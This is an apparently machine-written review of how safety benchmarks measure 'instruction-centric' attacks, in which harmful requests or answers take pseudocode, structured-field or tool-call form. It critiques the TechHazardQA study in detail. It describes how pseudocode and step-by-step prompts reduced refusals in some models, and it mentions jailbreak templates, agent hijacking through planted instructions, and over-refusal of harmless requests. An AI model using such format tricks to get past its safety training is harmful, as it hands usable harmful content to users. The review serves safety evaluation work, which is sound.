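# Benchmarks for instruction-centric attacks on language models: what they should measure and how to publish them safely

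## What instruction-centric attacks are and how safety benchmarks work

An instruction-centric attack is a harmful request to a large language model that relies on a coded, structured or symbolic form, either in the request or in the answer or action it demands. Large language models are programs that answer written requests with text, and current ones also write software and operate other programs. Developers train these models to decline harmful requests, and researchers check the result with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test requests with a rule for scoring the answers. Most of that training and testing uses ordinary sentences. A model that declines a harmful question in plain English might still answer it in pseudocode (an informal outline of a program for people to read), or carry out the harmful step through another program without explaining anything.

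### Safety training and refusals

A model gets most of its knowledge and skill, including its skill with code, from a first round of training on a very large amount of text. Safety training mostly comes afterwards. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, describes the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. The developer first gives the model example requests with good answers to imitate. People then compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns from these comparisons which kind of answer people prefer. Finally, the developer trains the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly, while limiting how far it can drift from its starting point. Some newer methods drop the separate reward model or replace some of the human comparisons with written principles. All of these methods use a finite set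 of examples, and only testing can show whether the behaviour extends to requests unlike those examples.

Safety training traditionally aimed to make models refuse unsafe requests. In the OpenAI paper *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain that refusal training sorts requests into those the model should answer in full and those it should turn down with a short apology. They consider this brittle and give an example that involves no code. They asked OpenAI's o3 model the same technical question in two wordings, and it answered the neutral one in full but refused the blunter one.

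OpenAI trained GPT-5 to use a wider range of responses. The model can answer directly, give a general "safe completion" without operational detail, or refuse and suggest something more useful. During reinforcement learning, each answer receives a helpfulness score h and a safety score s, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product, r = h × s. A detailed answer that clearly breaks the rules has s = 0, so its reward is 0 however helpful it is. A cautious general answer with h = 0.6 and s = 1 has a reward of 0.6.

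A safety benchmark should count unsafe compliance, meaning responses that give usable harmful content, rather than refusals, because a response can fail to refuse and still do no harm. A response can also sound like a refusal but still comply. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) counts an answer that wraps harmful content in a disclaimer as compliance. Counting unsafe compliance does not detect over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would have a perfect safety record despite being useless.

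### How a benchmark produces a score

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, break the procedure into parts. The tester starts with a list of n harmful requests, P₁ to Pₙ. In an attack, the tester transforms each request before sending it; in the plain condition it goes in unchanged. The system under test, with its settings fixed, returns a response R to each one. A judge J, which may be a person, a word-matching rule or another language model, labels the response 1 if it is unsafe and 0 if it is not. The attack success rate (ASR) is the average of the labels:

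ASR = [J(R₁; P₁) + J(R₂; P₂) + … + J(Rₙ; Pₙ)] / n

The judge assesses each response against the original request, so when the form changes, a fluent program that no longer serves the original aim should score 0.

Suppose a benchmark has 200 requests written in prose, and a model gives unsafe answers to 24 of them, or 12%. The tester then rewrites the same requests in a coded form, and the model gives unsafe answers to 46, or 23%. The difference, 11 percentage points, is the format gap. Each request and its coded version form a matched pair, and the gap measures the effect of the format only if the two versions differ in nothing else.

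Other conditions often differ too. Some studies send each request once, while others send it many times and keep the most harmful response. If a single attempt has a 5% chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in twenty is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A study that tried prose once and code twenty times could therefore report a large gap even if the form had no effect. Ulurmak and Kurban list six things a safety test has to state before anyone can interpret its score: what counts as harmful, what access the attacker has, how many attempts the attacker gets, how the judge treats refusals and partial answers, what happens on harmless requests, and exactly which model ran with which settings and tools.

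The judge needs particular care because one that errs more often on code than on prose would produce a format gap by itself. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish between the criterion testers care about, such as an expert's ruling on whether a response breaks a stated policy, and the judge that stands in for it. They also note that most studies of attacks equate safety with refusal, a convention that other researchers increasingly question.

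In red teaming, testers search freely for failures and change their approach as they find them. This can show that some coded request gets a harmful answer, but not how often this happens or whether it happens more than with prose, because the testers went looking for successes. Measuring that requires a benchmark, which has a fixed list of requests and a repeatable procedure.

### Three places where form can change

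A narrative query is a harmful request written in ordinary sentences that calls for an answer in prose. Its counterpart, the instruction-centric attack, takes its name from *How (un)ethical are instruction-centric responses of LLMs?* (2024), in which Banerjee, Layek and colleagues built a dataset of harmful questions that a model can answer either in "narrative text" or in pseudocode. They used "instruction-centric" only for answers that give pseudocode, a program or a code snippet in place of prose, so applying it to attacks, including requests and actions, stretches their term. The name isn't ideal, since every request to a model is an instruction of some kind. Here it refers only to instructions that a computer could follow, or nearly follow.

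The form of both a request and its reply can vary. For example, a plain request for a pancake recipe is a sentence, and the reply is a paragraph about flour, milk and a hot pan.

The first thing that can change is the format of the request. Instead of writing a sentence, the user fills in labelled fields, such as "dish: pancakes", "people: four" and "equipment: one pan". The reply may still be the same paragraph.

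The *answer* can change while the request remains an ordinary sentence. The user might want a table, with ingredients in one column and quantities in the next, or a function, which is a named block of code that takes inputs and carries out steps:

```
function make_pancakes(people):
    flour = 50 g × people
    milk  = 75 ml × people
    eggs  = people / 2
    whisk flour, milk and eggs into a batter
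    while batter remains:
        fry one ladle until golden on both sides
```

No computer could run this, but a cook could follow it as easily as the paragraph, because only the surface form (how the recipe looks) has changed.

The remaining place is the *action*. Developers often connect a model to tools, which are other programs it can operate by sending a structured message, called a tool call, with the tool's name and inputs. A model with access to a grocery shop could respond to the pancake request by ordering eggs and flour, without ever writing out the recipe.

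A harmful tool call may cause irreversible damage the moment it runs, whereas someone has to act on harmful text before it does damage. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) makes this distinction and scores text and tool calls separately. The text is safe if the model refuses and reveals no private data, and the tool use is safe if the model attempts no forbidden call. The paper's main measure counts interactions in which the model refuses in text but also makes a forbidden call. Separate averages would hide these cases, because a model that refuses in half its runs and makes a forbidden call in half its runs may do both in the same runs or in entirely different ones.

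An attack can also combine these changes, for instance by putting the request into fields and demanding a function in return. An experiment that makes both changes at once may find a large gap, but we can't tell from it which change produced the gap.

### Why form might matter

The main explanation comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which proposes two hypotheses about how safety training fails. One is mismatched generalisation, in which safety training does not carry over to a domain where the model has the relevant skill. This idea can be applied to the form of text. A model's first round of training contains a lot of code, tables and other structured text, so it learns to read and write them. Its safety training is much narrower, and Gupta and colleagues describe it as consisting overwhelmingly of text completions. The model may therefore have learned to decline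 in prose without learning to decline in every form it can use.

If this is right, a model that can't follow a notation will give no harmful answers in it. Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) saw this in *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, when they tested a model on an unfamiliar rewriting of text before any adaptation and recorded neither correct answers nor harmful ones. Low harm in a strange form is thus weak evidence of safety unless a comprehension check shows that the model can do harmless tasks in that form. The hypothesis also implies that a more capable model could be more exposed than a weaker one, since it can use more forms, unless its safety training has broadened at the same pace. *Jailbroken* draws a similar conclusion and calls for safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they protect. Its experiments used GPT-4 and Claude v1.3,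 which are several generations old, so its measurements are more dated than its argument.

Early evidence is mixed on whether training models to refuse harmful requests in prose also stops them from making harmful tool calls. In a small pilot, *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) trained several models on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless requests with normal answers, then tested their use of a search tool. In three combinations of model and training recipe, the models stopped making harmful calls and kept using the tool for harmless requests. In other combinations, the training had harmful side effects. One model also made fewer harmless calls, two stopped making them, and another produced repeated fragments of tool calls. Refusal learned in prose can evidently carry over to actions in some models, which counts against any version of the hypothesis that says it never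 does. But each result comes from a single training run.

The other failure that Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt proposed, competing objectives, explains some of the same facts differently. A model has learned both to follow instructions and to avoid harm, and some requests bring these aims into conflict. *When Choices Become Risks* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to the form of the answer. A refusal is a natural reply in open conversation, but a rigid answer format may leave no obvious place for one, so the model completes the format instead. On this account, the model may recognise the harm and still comply.

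The two accounts can be told apart because they suggest different remedies. If the cause is mismatched generalisation, safety training in the new form should help. If it is competing objectives, explicitly allowing the model to refuse should be enough, without changing the form. Chen and colleagues found that an explicit option to refuse, or a reminder about safety, greatly reduced unsafe answers in several strong models, often to almost none, though the effect varied between models. That fits competing objectives better, at least for the answer format they studied. They add that their formats also differed in how forceful the instructions were and how much elaboration was required, so the experiment does not isolate one cause. Both mechanisms could also operate at once.

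Form may matter less for safety than these accounts suggest, though it clearly affects ordinary test scores. Ulurmak and Kurban cite work by Sclar and colleagues in which small changes in prompt formatting moved the accuracy of one older model, LLaMA-2-13B, by up to 76 percentage points. But Ulurmak and Kurban don't assume the same for safety, where they call sensitivity to format "a testable concern rather than a demonstrated effect". An awkward format that makes a model worse at everything might also make it worse at causing harm.

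### Harmful topics and harmful forms

Some harmful content, such as malicious software, is code by nature. A model that supplies it in response to a plain English request has failed to decline a harmful topic. That failure is serious, but we can learn little from it about the effect of form, because the user asked for a program. A request for hate speech framed as a function, for example, is different because its aim has nothing to do with software.

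Code is more useful than prose for some requests but not for others. Someone with ten thousand names to sort needs a program rather than a paragraph on how sorting works, while a pancake recipe is equally useful as a paragraph or a function. So if a model's answers to harmful requests on a software topic score as more harmful in code than in prose, the code may just be more useful to an attacker. The effect of form is clearest on topics where code adds nothing.

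A benchmark therefore needs topics of both kinds and has to report them separately. Banerjee and colleagues partly did this. Cybersecurity is only one of the seven topics in their dataset, which also includes finance and public health, and they ran the same comparison on older sets of questions about hate speech and fake news. But the most common keywords under their nuclear heading include "malware" and "software tool", so some of those questions probably ask for software too. Separating topic from form would require sorting the questions one by one instead of relying on the topic labels.

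## Surveys of existing benchmarks: why most test requests are written as prose

Safety benchmarks usually sort their requests by topic and rarely by form, and reviews of benchmarks have mostly done the same. Three systematic reviews, one from 2024 and two from 2026, cover hundreds of benchmarks, but none has a category that separates requests in sentences from requests in code, or prose answers from pseudocode. The reviews therefore don't include a count of safety tests that use prose, though it's fair to conclude from indirect evidence that most do.

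### What the reviews recorded

Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2024) catalogued 144 open datasets published between June 2018 and December 2024 in *SafetyPrompts*. They started with 44 they knew of, added 51 suggested by researchers who had seen the list online, and found another 49 by following references. They filled in 23 fields for each dataset, including whether its entries were chat, multiple choice, autocomplete or other. They counted 88 datasets of chat-style questions and instructions, 24 of multiple-choice questions and 9 of text for the model to complete.

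These categories are too coarse to show whether a dataset uses prose. A request for a pancake recipe and a request for a code function would both count as chat. A free-text field holds further detail about the entries, but no field covers the form of the answer. Röttger and colleagues also left out datasets aimed at code-generating models, such as CyberSecEval, a test of coding assistants, though they included a set of requests for help with cyberattacks from the CyberSecEval paper. Their catalogue therefore contains little code partly because of how they defined their subject.

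The largest of the reviews is *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* by Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026). They searched for papers by keyword, screened the abstracts by hand and coded the benchmarks in batches. New patterns stopped appearing after about 160 benchmarks, and they continued to 210 to confirm this. They recorded whether each benchmark tests known or unknown risks, uses fixed data, scores responses pass or fail, grades severity, deals with uncertainty, ties its measures to outside standards and stops after one exchange. Of the 210, 170 test known risks with predetermined requests, 89% use fixed data and 68% consist of single exchanges.

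None of this shows what the requests look like, since a fixed list of requests in pseudocode would get the same codes as a fixed list of questions. The sample includes AgentDojo and InjecAgent, which check whether a model makes harmful tool calls, and XSTest, a set of harmless questions that an overcautious model might refuse. All three are in the same table, and no column shows whether a benchmark tests a model's actions or its written answers. Yu and colleagues also ask readers to treat their exact counts as indications of a trend.

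*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reviews 40 benchmarks for agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools. It comes closest to recording form because it codes what each benchmark allows the model to do. The model can use tools in 39 of the benchmarks and can only write text in the other. This coding covers one way a response can change form, from text to action. It does not cover how the request is written, or whether the same request also appears in a version that calls for a written answer.

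Li, Fung and colleagues also looked for benchmarks that test robustness, which includes whether a model behaves the same way when a request is reworded without changing its meaning. Seven of the 40 touch on robustness, and none makes it the main purpose. The first author did the initial coding alone, using language models to flag cells for rechecking, so a second reader might classify some borderline cases differently, but that is unlikely to explain a count of zero. To fill the gap, they recommend at least five paraphrases of every test case. That would be an improvement, although paraphrasing a sentence doesn't test requests in forms other than prose.

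Their own experiment shows why a benchmark's omissions matter. They ran twelve models on four agent benchmarks and measured how far the safety rankings agreed, using Kendall's W, which is 0 when rankings have nothing in common and 1 when they are identical. W was 0.10, no better than chance. GPT-5.4 had an unsafe score of 0.04 on AgentHarm, where users ask for harmful tasks, but 1.00 on AgentDojo, where attackers plant instructions in the agent's data to try to take control of it. Grok 4.20 scored 0.74 on AgentHarm and 0.40 on AgentDojo. The benchmarks differ in the source of the attack, the tools and the scoring all at once, so the disagreement can't be traced to form. But it does make it risky to assume that a good result on one kind of test carries over to another.

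### The standard lists of harmful requests

Much research on attacks draws on a few public lists: AdvBench, from 2023, and HarmBench, JailbreakBench, SORRY-Bench and SG-Bench, from 2024. HarmBench and JailbreakBench each standardise a set of harmful behaviours and supply a language model to judge the responses. In one HarmBench setting, testers insert each behaviour into jailbreak templates, which are prompts users have written to get around safety training. This changes the text around the request but not the request itself.

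Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) report in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* that most benchmarks present each request in a single standard wording. To find out what this misses, they took 370 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench and added four versions of each: a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of Chinese and English, and an indirect question. They prepared these in advance so that all five models received identical text. Their dataset is therefore a more careful successor to the older lists, although the models tested, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are no longer current.

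No version was consistently the most dangerous. Of 20 comparisons with the standard wording, six showed a statistically significant difference, and in most of those the new version produced fewer unsafe answers. But different requests failed in different versions, which an average for each version would not show. Depending on the model, 5% to 13% of requests got a safe answer in the standard wording and an unsafe one in at least one other version.

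Repeated attempts can produce extra failures by themselves, so Zhou and colleagues also sent the standard wording five times to two of the models. The safety label never changed for any of the 370 requests. They ran this check at temperature 0, a setting that removes most of the randomness from a model's answers, so ordinary users would see more variation. They did not run it on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which showed the largest effect. For the two models they did check, the results are good evidence that wording caused the new failures.

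They also applied the same procedure to 250 harmless requests from XSTest. For between 6% and 18% of these, models answered the standard wording but refused at least one other version. Rewording therefore seems to make models less predictable in both directions, not just less safe, though the harmless requests do not match the harmful ones item by item.

All five versions are still sentences. The same is largely true of SORRY-Bench, which varies the wording of its requests. A reworded question can show whether a model's refusals depend on particular phrases, but it still calls for the same kind of answer. SG-Bench also varies the task and the type of prompt, which can show whether safe behaviour carries over from one use of a model to another. But two different tasks are not a matched pair, so a difference in their scores is not a format gap.

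### Benchmarks that ask for harmful programs

Some benchmarks ask for code. Al-Kaswan, Deatc and colleagues (2025), in *Code Red!*, built one because earlier tests of harmful content had focused mainly on natural language. Their dataset, Hammurabi's Code, has 509 handwritten requests in three groups: copyright violations, malicious software, and a broader group of unfair or dangerous uses. They dropped vague requests and those with an obvious harmless use, then tested 70 models. Models trained for code were no better at avoiding harm than general ones. Larger models tended to be less harmful, which is somewhat at odds with the idea that models more skilled with code are more exposed, but they may also have had better safety training.

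Each response gets one of four labels: a refusal, a refusal with some harmless information, an answer with a warning, or a direct answer. These labels are more informative than pass or fail, but they don't show whether the answer contains a program, so a model could get the worst label for a detailed explanation in prose. The taxonomy also sorts requests by topic, with 26 subcategories such as ransomware, trademarks and biased code.

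Al-Kaswan and colleagues describe CyberSecEval as having two parts. The first uses programs that scan for known weaknesses to check whether coding assistants produce insecure code, so it tests for careless mistakes rather than compliance with harmful requests. The second consists of requests for help with cyberattacks, based on a public catalogue of attack tactics. One language model describes what each answer would make possible, and another assesses how harmful that would be.

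These benchmarks cover a real danger that question-and-answer tests miss, and developers of coding tools should use them. They are less useful for isolating the effect of a request's form, because much of the material requested in them is inherently software. They also don't test how models respond when a harmful request unrelated to software is written as a function or asks for one.

The table compares several of these benchmarks with AIR-Bench 2024, a general safety benchmark that Yu and colleagues examine in detail. The entries for HarmBench and JailbreakBench draw on work by Zhou and colleagues and by Yu and colleagues.

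| Benchmark | Requests | What testers score | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Standard list of harmful behaviours, in some settings placed inside jailbreak templates | Whether the attack succeeded | Llama 2 model fine-tuned for the task |
| JailbreakBench | Standard list of harmful behaviours | Whether the attack succeeded | Llama 3 model chosen for its agreement with people |
| AIR-Bench 2024 | Mostly model-written requests that people reviewed, one exchange each | Compliance, unclear response or refusal | GPT-4o, checked against people |
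| Zhou and colleagues | 370 harmful requests in five versions, plus 250 harmless requests | Refusal and unsafe compliance, separately | Claude, checked against a person |
| CyberSecEval | Coding tasks and requests for help with cyberattacks | Insecure code and help with attacks | Scanning programs for the code, two language models for the attacks |
| Hammurabi's Code | 509 handwritten requests for harmful software work | Four labels, from refusal to direct answer | Small classifier trained on human labels |

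### Why sentences became the default

Most test requests are written as prose partly because benchmarks follow the way people use models. Röttger and colleagues found that early datasets often gave models an unfinished sentence, which suited the models of the time, and that questions and instructions replaced this format once chat systems arrived. They focused on chat because users mostly interact with models that way. If formats follow use, the growth of coding tools and agents should bring more varied tests. This seems to have begun, as the number of agent benchmarks in Li, Fung and colleagues' collection grew from two in 2023 to 40 by early 2026.

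Researchers also reuse one another's prompts. Of the 59 datasets from 2024 in *SafetyPrompts*, 34 took some or all of their entries from older ones, compared with 10 of 43 the year before. For example, Anthropic's 2022 red-teaming dataset contains conversations in which 324 people tried to make models misbehave. Al-Kaswan and colleagues describe these attacks as mostly general ones in natural language, with nothing specific to software. ALERT, a later benchmark, uses prompts extracted from that dataset and adds others generated from templates. The reuse is well documented, and we can reasonably infer that it helped to spread prose, because prose prompts copied unchanged remain prose. However, reuse doesn't have to preserve the form, since Zhou and colleagues also started from old requests but rewrote every one of them.

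Reviewers also openly cite convenience. Yu and colleagues write that current benchmarks mostly rely on predefined prompts "optimized for ease of measurement". This is their judgement, not a measured result, and it applies to much more than the form of requests. Still, small choices in a test can favour prose unintentionally. Zhou and colleagues cut off every response after 256 tokens, or roughly 200 words of English. That is long enough to show whether a model has started to give harmful advice, but it would cut many programs off halfway through.

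The remaining explanations are inferences. One concerns the policies that benchmarks are based on. AIR-Bench 2024 draws its categories from 8 government regulations and 16 company policies, and compares its coverage with that of earlier benchmarks by the share of those categories each includes. A rule against helping with fraud applies to both a paragraph and a program, so the people who write such rules have little reason to mention form. A researcher who turns each category into a set of questions can therefore produce a benchmark that looks complete because it covers every topic, even if all the questions have the same form.

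The need to check judges may also discourage researchers from adding formats other than prose, although none of the reviews asked benchmark developers about this. When Zhou and colleagues added Chinese and mixed-language versions, they also had to check their judge on them. A person labelled 185 responses without seeing the judge's labels, and the two sets of labels agreed well in each language. They also tried a simple word-matching rule, which missed most of the unsafe answers. Adding pseudocode to a benchmark would require another such check, by people who can read code.

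Prose is also easier to write than a table or a list of fields. People, mostly the researchers themselves, wrote 70 of the 144 datasets in *SafetyPrompts* by hand. But ease of writing explains the early benchmarks better than the recent ones. Language models generated the entries for 21 of the 102 datasets published from 2023 on, and templates can multiply entries with almost no effort. One dataset on social bias combines 26 sentence templates with about 600 descriptions of people into 459,800 test cases. The same technique could put each request into either format, so effort can't be the whole explanation. Habit probably matters too.

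### What gaps in coverage can and cannot show

A survey can show that published benchmarks omit something if its categories would have captured it. The best-supported gap is robustness in agent benchmarks, because Li, Fung and colleagues looked for it specifically. The evidence for a shortage of coded requests is weaker, since it rests on the large share of chat-style datasets and on researchers' descriptions of earlier work, and some relevant datasets fell outside the reviews' scope.

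Surveys also miss unpublished tests. Röttger and colleagues looked at 29 leading model releases as of July 2024 and found that 16 included at least some numerical safety results. Of those, 11 relied at least partly on undisclosed data. Some of that private testing may well have used code or structured text. The figures are now two years old.

Even a confirmed gap in testing would not show that models fail on the untested forms. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, most of the significant changes from new wording made models safer, so an untested form might be harmless or even protective. It might also look harmless only because models can't yet use it. Li, Fung and colleagues cite WASP, a test of agents that browse the web, which describes "security by incompetence" because some attacks failed only when the agent couldn't carry them out.

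## A dataset that compares prose answers with pseudocode answers

Banerjee and colleagues built TechHazardQA because they knew of no benchmark for harmful questions that call for a program instead of prose. It has about 7,745 questions, and the prose and pseudocode answers to each one nearly form a matched pair. Two of the four models they tested gave harmful answers far more often in pseudocode than in prose. However, their comparison changes more than the form of the answer, and the figure in their abstract doesn't describe the gap between the two forms.

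### How the test works

The questions cover biotechnology, nuclear technology, chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity, finance, social media, and public health. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (Banerjee, 2025), a doctoral thesis that includes the study, lists between 1,044 and 1,177 questions for each domain. The team generated them with Mistral-V2, a language model chosen for its weak safeguards, and asked it for questions that could be answered in either prose or pseudocode. The model produced ordinary questions as well as harmful ones, and the team removed the ordinary ones by hand. An early version of the dataset had about 1,850 questions.

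The four models date from 2023, and anyone can download them. Llama-2-7b and Llama-2-13b come from Meta, which trained them extensively for safety. Mistral-V2 and Mixtral 8x7B come from the French company Mistral AI. Mistral-V2 answered questions that it had written itself, which may have affected its results. For Mixtral, the paper links to a base version, which has no safety training. If the team ran that version, its results can't show how well safety training carries over to code.

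Each model received every question with a prompt for a prose answer and with a prompt for pseudocode. Both prompts came in three variants, one plain, one with a worked example and one with an instruction to proceed step by step. GPT-4 then judged, yes or no, whether each answer raised ethical concerns. Three engineering students judged a random 30% of the answers and agreed with GPT-4 on 97.5% of them.

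### Large gaps in two of the four models

In biotechnology, GPT-4 flagged 48.7% of Llama-2-13b's pseudocode answers and 10.5% of its prose answers, a format gap of 38 percentage points. For Mixtral, GPT-4 flagged more of the prose answers (84.9%) than the pseudocode answers (60.5%). The table averages the plain-prompt results across all seven domains, using the figures in Banerjee's thesis.

| Model | Harmful in prose | Harmful in pseudocode | Average format gap | Range across domains |
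|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13b | 10% | 47% | +37 points | +27 to +47 |
| Llama-2-7b | 24% | 83% | +59 points | +46 to +69 |
| Mistral-V2 | 66% | 63% | −3 points | −18 to +6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 87% | 70% | −17 points | −25 to −13 |

Pseudocode was worse than prose in 17 of the 28 combinations of model and domain. Fourteen of these involved Llama models and the other three involved Mistral-V2. With about 1,100 questions in each domain, chance could move a gap by roughly four points in either direction. Some of Mistral-V2's differences are therefore too small to interpret, including its 0.8-point gap on social media, but the Llama models' gaps are much too large to be chance.

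Banerjee and colleagues write that Mistral-V2's pseudocode answers were far more harmful than its prose answers in every domain except finance and public health. Their figures show two more exceptions. Prose was more harmful by 10 points in biotechnology, and the two forms were almost level in chemical weapons.

The models with large gaps between prose and pseudocode are the ones that usually declined in prose. Mixtral gave harmful prose answers to 87% of the questions, so pseudocode had little room to be worse. Mismatched generalisation would produce this pattern, because a model can only lose its safeguards in code if it has some in prose. But competing objectives could produce it too, since the pseudocode prompt sets a rigid task. Neither explanation accounts for Llama-2-7b doing worse in pseudocode than Mixtral despite much more safety training. Both well-safeguarded models also belong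 to one family, so the pattern may reflect something particular to Llama 2.

### Where "2–38%" comes from

According to the abstract, asking for instruction-centric answers increases unethical responses by 2–38%. The closest match in the results comes from comparing pseudocode answers to the plain prompt with pseudocode answers to the step-by-step prompt. The step-by-step prompt increased harmful answers in 26 of the 28 combinations, by 1.7 to 38.4 points. The abstract's range can't refer to the format gaps, which run from −25 to +69 points. The match may be a coincidence, since Banerjee and colleagues do not explain their calculation and the same range appeared with the early version of the dataset, when the individual results were somewhat different.

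Whatever its origin, the range understates the effect in the Llama models, whose smallest gap is 27 points, and does not show the reversal in Mixtral. Yet *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise, and Safe* (Banerjee and Mukherjee, 2026), a short summary of the doctoral work, repeats the range as an increase found "even in extensively safety-trained models", which are the models it describes least well.

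The average format gap across all four models is 18.9 points. This number appears in the published abstract only as the starting point for a separate claim about model editing, a way of altering what a model has stored without retraining it. Banerjee and colleagues report that a single edit widened the average gap from 18.9 to 56.7 points, but 56.7 is roughly the gap for the edited Llama-2-7b alone, and that model already had a gap of 58.5 points before the edit.

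### What changed besides the form

The prose prompt asks for only the answer, which discourages warnings and comments. The pseudocode prompt is longer, presents the question as a task, and gives more guidance on the structure of the answer. Any of these differences could make a refusal less likely, even if the model replied in prose. A third prompt that kept the pseudocode prompt's framing and guidance but asked for prose would have helped to separate these effects from the effect of pseudocode.

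The first prompt also contains no instruction to answer in prose. A model will usually reply in sentences by default, but some of the questions are requests for software, and the example question that Banerjee and colleagues quote specifies a programming language. A model that answers it could write a program in response to either prompt. They don't describe checking what form the answers took, so some of the pairs may contain two programs and no prose.

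The dataset may also favour topics where code is useful, because the team wanted questions that suit both forms. Two older lists help to test whether this explains the gap. AdvBench has 520 harmful instructions, and NicheHazardQA has about 500 questions on subjects such as hate speech, fake news and cruelty. NicheHazardQA comes from *Sowing the Wind, Reaping the Whirlwind* (2024), which studies whether model editing makes answers less ethical, so its purpose was unrelated to pseudocode.

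The gaps were just as large on these lists. On AdvBench with plain prompts, GPT-4 flagged 91.0% of Llama-2-7b's pseudocode answers and 24.0% of its prose answers. For questions about hate speech, the figures were 92.0% and 24.6%. Code is no more useful than prose for spreading hatred, so its usefulness for certain topics can't explain the whole gap.

Other results from the older lists are harder to interpret. All four models scored within about nine points of one another on these lists but differed widely on TechHazardQA, and Banerjee and colleagues don't explain why. Adding a worked example also raised the share of harmful prose answers from 30.1% to 95.0% on fake news and from 35.3% to 95.0% on weapons technology, so prose answers were harmful more often than pseudocode on both topics. No other topic in NicheHazardQA went above 41% in prose. The jump in just these two topics may be due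 more to the chosen examples than to the form of the answer.

The same group later narrowed its view of which questions suit pseudocode. In *SafeInfer*, a paper on a method for making models safer, Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2024) write that instruction-centric prompts are only possible with TechHazardQA. If so, the pseudocode answers to the older questions may not have been real answers.

### What GPT-4 counted as harmful

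The team asked GPT-4 whether each answer raised ethical concerns, which is a lower bar than unsafe compliance. The yes-or-no question was also ambiguous, because it asked whether the text met ethical standards or contained something concerning, and a yes could mean either. By the team's description, GPT-4 received the answer without the original question, so it had little basis for deciding whether a program served the user's aim.

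A program can state its purpose without achieving it, as in this function:

```
function make_pancakes(people):
    prepare_batter(people)
    cook_batter()
    serve_pancakes()
```

The pseudocode looks like a pancake recipe, but a cook would learn nothing from it because it has no ingredients or quantities and its three steps call other functions that are undefined. If making pancakes were unethical, though, GPT-4 might flag it based on the function names alone.

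Something similar happens in one pair of answers that Banerjee and colleagues print. The prose answer is a refusal, and the pseudocode answer consists of functions with alarming names and placeholder arithmetic that would accomplish nothing. If GPT-4 flagged the pseudocode, that pair added to the format gap even though neither answer would help an attacker. Other pseudocode answers in the paper are more detailed, and there is no count of the empty outlines.

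The students' 97.5% agreement with GPT-4 can't settle this. If the students answered the same question as GPT-4, their agreement shows that GPT-4 recognises ethical concerns much as people do. That is useful to know, but it doesn't show that the answers are usable. The paper also doesn't report agreement separately for prose and pseudocode, so an error that mainly affects one format could go unnoticed.

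It's also unclear how many answers the students read. With four models, two forms and three variants of each prompt, 7,745 questions would produce about 186,000 answers. A 30% sample would be more than 55,000 answers, which is a lot for three people to read. The early version of the paper gives the same sample share and agreement rate but had about a quarter as many questions, so the students may have checked only those earlier answers.

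Adding harmless requests for pseudocode in the same domains would have shown how often GPT-4 flags harmless code and whether the pseudocode prompt makes models more willing to answer everything. Llama-2-7b may refuse too much in prose. *SafeInfer* reports an over-refusal rate of 17.8% for it on the harmless questions in XSTest, compared with 5.2% for Mistral-V2. If the pseudocode prompt also removed refusals of harmless requests, it would be making the model less likely to refuse in general, and some of that change would be welcome.

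### A second score that disagrees

Banerjee and colleagues also scored the answers with a reward model and treated lower rewards as greater harm. On this measure, Mixtral's pseudocode was more harmful than its prose in six of the seven domains, whereas GPT-4 had flagged more of Mixtral's prose answers in all seven. The two measures also differ for Mistral-V2 in four domains. For the Llama models, pseudocode was more harmful on both measures in every domain.

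Both measures could be accurate for Mixtral if fewer of its pseudocode answers than its prose answers were harmful, but the harmful ones were more severe. A reward model can also give an answer a low score for reasons unrelated to harm. People who ask a question in prose may prefer an answer in prose, and a reward model that had learned this preference would give pseudocode a low score whatever it contained.

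The measures also gave opposite results on whether including a worked example in the prompt made the model safer. For Llama-2-7b's pseudocode answers on finance, the share that GPT-4 flagged fell from 88.3% to 65.2%, while the harm score based on the reward model rose from 2.88 to 4.78.

### The evidence that survives

A general bias against code in GPT-4's judgements can't explain all of this, because GPT-4 accepted about 30% of Mixtral's pseudocode answers and flagged its prose answers more often. The gap in the Llama models would also remain even if every flagged program were an empty outline, since they attempted 47% and 83% of the harmful tasks in pseudocode after mostly declining the same questions in prose. At a minimum, then, the pseudocode prompt greatly reduced refusals in both Llama models. It isn't known how many of those attempts were usable, or how much of the effect came from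 pseudocode rather than from the rest of the prompt.

A smaller test by the same group supports this reading. *SafeInfer* tested Llama-2-7b and Mistral-V2 on up to 100 TechHazardQA questions from each domain, again with GPT-4 as the judge. Llama-2-7b gave harmful answers to 43.0% of the questions when asked directly and 86.9% with the instruction-centric prompt. For Mistral-V2, the figures were 72.4% and 57.6%. Llama again showed a large increase, and the decrease for Mistral-V2 was clearer than in the larger test.

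The numbers were less consistent between the two studies. Llama-2-7b's rate for direct questions in the smaller study was nearly double the 24% in the larger one, possibly because the direct questions did not include the instruction to give only the answer, though the smaller sample also contained different questions. For Mistral-V2, the step-by-step prompt raised harmful pseudocode answers from 63% to 85% on average in the larger study but lowered them from 57.6% to 41.4% in the smaller one.

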